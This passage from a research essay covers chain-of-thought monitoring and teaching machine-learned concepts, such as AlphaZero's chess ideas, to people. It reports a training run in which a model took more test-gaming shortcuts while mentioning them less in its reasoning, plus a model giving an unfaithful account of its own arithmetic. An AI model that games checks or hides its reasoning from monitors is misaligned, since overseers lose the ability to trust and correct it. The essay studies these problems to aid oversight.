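OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and that some changes to a model's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

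A model can reason silently using familiar concepts. For example, it may represent "spider" as an intermediate step when it answers the question about spider legs without writing anything else. As written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will depend more on tools that read activations, and those tools will work better if the model uses concepts people have.

### Does the pressure change the thinking or only the report?

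Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks human, as developers might do to keep its thinking human, can go wrong. Google discovered this by accident in a small training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* describes the run in a passage that Cheng quotes. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, such as changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

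During the run, traits associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. But the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, so someone judging it by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew as fast as those traits, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

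Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the other run.

The penalty clearly failed to stop the shortcuts, but its effect on the model's thinking is less clear. The model may have kept considering shortcuts in the same way and only stopped writing about them, or it may have started taking them with less deliberation. Researchers can't tell which happened from the written text alone, but they could use a tool like the Jacobian lens to check whether the same concepts were still active.

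A model's report of its reasoning can look human even without a training penalty for looking otherwise. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found no sign that it had used this method. The model probably learned to explain addition from human explanations and learned to add by whatever method gave correct answers.

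However, training on what a model says can sometimes change how it thinks. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks partly with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say could change its thinking. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, although the training had never directly rewarded that behaviour. The lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honest" in these situations, and removing the corresponding activity in the model largely undid the improvement.

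In Google's run, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving something out. In the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, it had to produce the right principles for each situation, which may have required it to represent them in advance. This might explain the different results, but the experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

Developers therefore can't assume that human-looking reasoning comes from human concepts. They can check by altering the activity that seems to carry a concept and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. They would also need to keep some of their tools out of training. If they rewarded a model when the tools produced innocent descriptions of its activations, it might learn to represent the same plans in a form that gets those descriptions, and its concepts could end up further from human ones.

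## Teaching machine concepts to people

People could try to learn a model's concepts instead of training the model to use human ones. The model could then form unfamiliar concepts, as long as someone could teach them to people. Researchers have tested this most directly in chess, with AlphaZero.

### Human concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero was trained without any human games, so it can't have learned human chess concepts by imitation. Its neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who is likely to win. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations.

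McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program with explicit rules for judging things like king safety. The probes could recover many of the concepts, at least in part, from the trained network's activity, but did badly on an untrained network. AlphaZero had also learned roughly the same piece values that people teach beginners.

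This is good evidence that a system can arrive at human concepts without human data, although people did invent the game. But AlphaZero learned to open differently from people. Early human players nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn and only gradually adopted other first moves, while AlphaZero started by treating all twenty possible first moves alike and then narrowed them down.

AlphaZero's preferences also varied between training runs. In one common opening, grandmasters consider two of Black's replies about equally good. AlphaZero strongly preferred one of them in two of four training runs and the other in the remaining two. Being very good at chess therefore doesn't lead to a single style of play.

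McGrath and colleagues also extracted patterns from AlphaZero's network without using human labels. Most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained, which left open whether AlphaZero had concepts that people lacked.

### How researchers searched for new concepts

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one much stronger than the other, chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

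In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play it would choose and others it would reject. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in the network's activity that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and *z*⁻ the activity along a rejected one. The product *v* · *z* measures how far the activity lies along *v*. If AlphaZero chose a line because it made the rooks more active, for example, *v* might track rook activity. Reversing the inequality finds plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. The researchers favoured directions that used few of the layer's numbers, to leave out irrelevant information.

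This gave them many candidates, including familiar concepts and patterns that applied to only one position. They used two tests to filter them.

**Teachability.** For each candidate, the researchers collected other positions where the same direction distinguished the chosen line from the rejected ones. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on examples of a concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

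To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. They kept a candidate only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

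The novelty test shows that a candidate fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, but it can't show that nobody had thought of the idea before. The researchers point out that describing a new concept in words would tend to make it sound like an old one.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters who have won world championship titles took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, which nobody named or explained to them. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

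The table shows the anonymous scores from the later version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

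Overall, their success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The researchers report that the average improvement was statistically significant, but a simple count of the concepts is less convincing. If improvement and decline had been equally likely for each of the ten concepts that changed, at least eight would have improved about one time in eighteen.

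The larger problem is that the study had no human comparison group. The AI students that learned a concept could be compared with others that had studied random positions, but all four grandmasters studied examples of the concepts. They might have improved just as much after studying any of AlphaZero's games, perhaps because they became more willing to consider slow or strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who already look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

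### The concept or only the moves?

The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters couldn't have solved them by memorizing AlphaZero's moves. One grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for one concept but two of the last four. In one of the first four, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn. AlphaZero then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it straight away.

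This seems to waste a move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king less protected. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a bad trade, and still have the better position. If Black's pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose. After reading the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained how it weakened Black's position.

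However, it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The researchers describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position and restrict the opponent, but that would fit a lot of good chess. They admit it may not capture the concept fully, so they can't say exactly what the grandmaster was supposed to have learned.

Counting correct moves can also overestimate or underestimate how much someone understands. In a puzzle for another concept, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's pawn move but missed the queen move that was part of the same plan. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. They may have understood the idea but trusted their usual strategies more.

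*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which a person who has studied a machine concept predicts which new examples the machine would place under it. In chess, the best examples would be those where the concept and a simpler rule, such as "look for a slow move", give different answers.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from an experiment with 1,155 participants and a comparison group, that people can learn a general strategy from a machine. Players chose a path through a network of links that each added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach much more valuable links later. Every network was new, so remembering a particular path didn't help.

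The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of players. After the first generation, players could choose someone from the previous generation to learn from. Fifteen groups contained only people, and one of their 600 members discovered the strategy. The other fifteen groups had three computer players in the first generation. In nine of these, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. In each generation after the computer players, about 30–50% of players described the strategy when asked how they had played.

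This shows that people can learn a machine's discovery, use it in new situations and pass it on. But the strategy can be stated in one sentence using only familiar concepts. AlphaZero's ideas were much harder to state, and the evidence that people learned them is weaker.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no names for what they were learning, which would make the concepts hard to discuss. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts and training language models to understand them.

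A language model stores each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. To add a word, the researchers give it a new embedding and put it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". Each prompt comes with one answer that shows the intended quality and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding until the model is more likely to give the first kind of answer than the second. The model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

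They tested this on Gemma with two human concepts:

- **Length.** When they asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words in ordinary English, Gemma never produced the right length in their tests. With an invented word that meant "make sure of this length", it succeeded much more often.
- **Diversity.** They asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after a hundred tries. An invented word for varied answers made it far more likely to succeed.

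While these examples teach human concepts to a machine, the researchers also tried the other direction by training a word for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote in an effusive style. When they asked for an extremely "not good" one, it refused to give a recipe. Gemma's average scores for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word captured its standards only roughly.

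Hewitt and colleagues defend new words against the objection that people can already describe any concept in ordinary language. They argue that a long description is hard to use. Someone who had to define "house" every time could hardly talk about a houseboat. But they also accept that people can have a word for a concept without understanding it, which was the problem with "gloobish".

A model may be able to explain its new words. In the experiments that produced "lack", Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what seven invented words meant, then replaced each word in the prompt with Gemma's explanation. They scored the results on a scale where 0% was Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% matched the training examples. The invented words averaged 92%, long explanations 83%, and the best one-word synonyms 39%. Some explanations failed badly, such as the one for a word that made Gemma overuse "like".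 The word scored 103%, but its explanation scored 32%.

This test shows whether an explanation works on the model, but not whether it informs a person. "Lack" worked on Gemma but would only puzzle a person. Gemma's description of its word for deliberately wrong answers referred to "a digital shrug", missing words and unfinished sentences. A reader would expect incomplete answers and might not realize that a complete, fluent answer could also be wrong. Explanations need to be tested on people too.

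### Repairing misunderstandings during a task

People and AI systems also need to notice when they mean different things by the same word. Subramonyam and colleagues propose ways for a person and a system to do this while working together. The person would correct the system's interpretation of the request instead of repeatedly asking for new versions.

For the children's poster, the system might first list the features it associates with "appealing", such as bright colours and cartoons. The person could then correct it by adding information, such as that children will see the poster from across a hallway. They could also suggest a comparison, such as a children's museum rather than a birthday party, or change the priorities directly by saying that readability matters more than novelty.

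The aim is for people and AI to agree on what a word means closely enough for the task. They might associate very different things with the word without causing any problem, but even a small disagreement about a safety requirement could matter a great deal. Reaching this level of agreement is easier than teaching someone a new concept, and it could prevent many everyday mistakes.

Subramonyam and colleagues illustrate the proposal with problems that users of earlier systems had reported, but they haven't tested whether their method would have solved them. They also warn that the system's stated interpretation may not reflect its internal processing. For example, Claude gave a schoolbook account of how it had added two numbers, which didn't match its internal processing. Correcting the stated interpretation therefore helps only if the system's behaviour also changes.

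### Can people learn fast enough?

Machines can form concepts much faster than people can learn them. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, the first generation had five minutes to practise. People completed six networks in that time, and the computer players completed 1,000. In the chess study, some of the world's best players spent a lot of time on three or four concepts each and still gave different answers from AlphaZero's on about half of the final puzzles.

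A large model could have far more concepts to teach. In one layer of the protein model ESM-2, about 7,700 features matched nothing in the database of known biology. If one in ten of these were an unfamiliar concept, and each took a specialist a week to learn, one person would need about fifteen years to learn them all. By then, developers would have replaced the model many times. A team could share the work, but each member would understand only part of the model.

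Developers could ask people to learn only the concepts behind the most important decisions. They would first have to find out which concepts those were, perhaps by altering each one and measuring the effect. They could also make a system wait until people had caught up, but it would then lose some of the speed that made it useful.

People may also be able to learn some concepts but find them impractical to use. For example, someone could understand AlphaZero's plan and still be unable to carry it out. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero can defend complicated positions because it can calculate so much, while people often choose a simpler move with less risk of a mistake.

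The researchers selected concepts that another program could learn from examples, so their success with grandmasters doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. They also searched only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity. This method would have missed concepts with a more complicated form, which might be harder to teach.

### Relying on the machine as teacher

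If the machine is the only expert, its students may have no way to notice its mistakes. The grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's. This is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero has a record of winning games. Where nobody can check results independently, students who learned a machine's mistaken concept would still be marked correct.

People will readily learn from a machine that appears successful. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, the first people who could choose a teacher saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation, without knowing which were computers. About 90% chose a computer. Their trust was justified because the scores were accurate. An AI system that explains a medical or political judgement may have no such record.

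A system's training could also make it a misleading teacher. If developers rewarded it whenever students said they understood, it might learn to give simple, familiar explanations whether or not they were true. The "reporter" for the AI that guarded a diamond could fail in the same way. The danger is greatest for concepts that are hard to explain, because a false explanation of them may be much easier to follow than the true one.

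Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed a standard in 1988 that depends less on what students say. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he reserved the term "ultra-strong" machine learning for a system that teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform measurably better than they would without its help. In chess, this would mean measuring whether the grandmasters won more games than similar players who had studied on their own.

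*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared participants who learned from examples alone, participants who also received explanations generated with a language model, and participants who received short explanations by a human expert. They practised on electrical circuits and then tried to apply the same strategy to two other kinds of problem. The study concluded that the generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a model's explanations don't necessarily teach people anything useful.

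Better performance doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since a student could improve by learning a different concept that happens to work. Researchers could check by altering the concept inside the machine and asking students to predict how its behaviour would change. Schut and colleagues altered familiar chess concepts in this way, but didn't ask students for predictions. When they strengthened a concept in AlphaZero's activity, it often solved more puzzles on that theme. A student who had learned one of the new concepts should be able to predict which of AlphaZero's moves would change if researchers strengthened or suppressed it.

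Passing all these tests would show that a student had learned one concept, but not that the system relied on that concept alone when it made a particular decision. A supervisor could understand everything the system had taught them and still miss a harmful plan that depended on a concept it hadn't taught.
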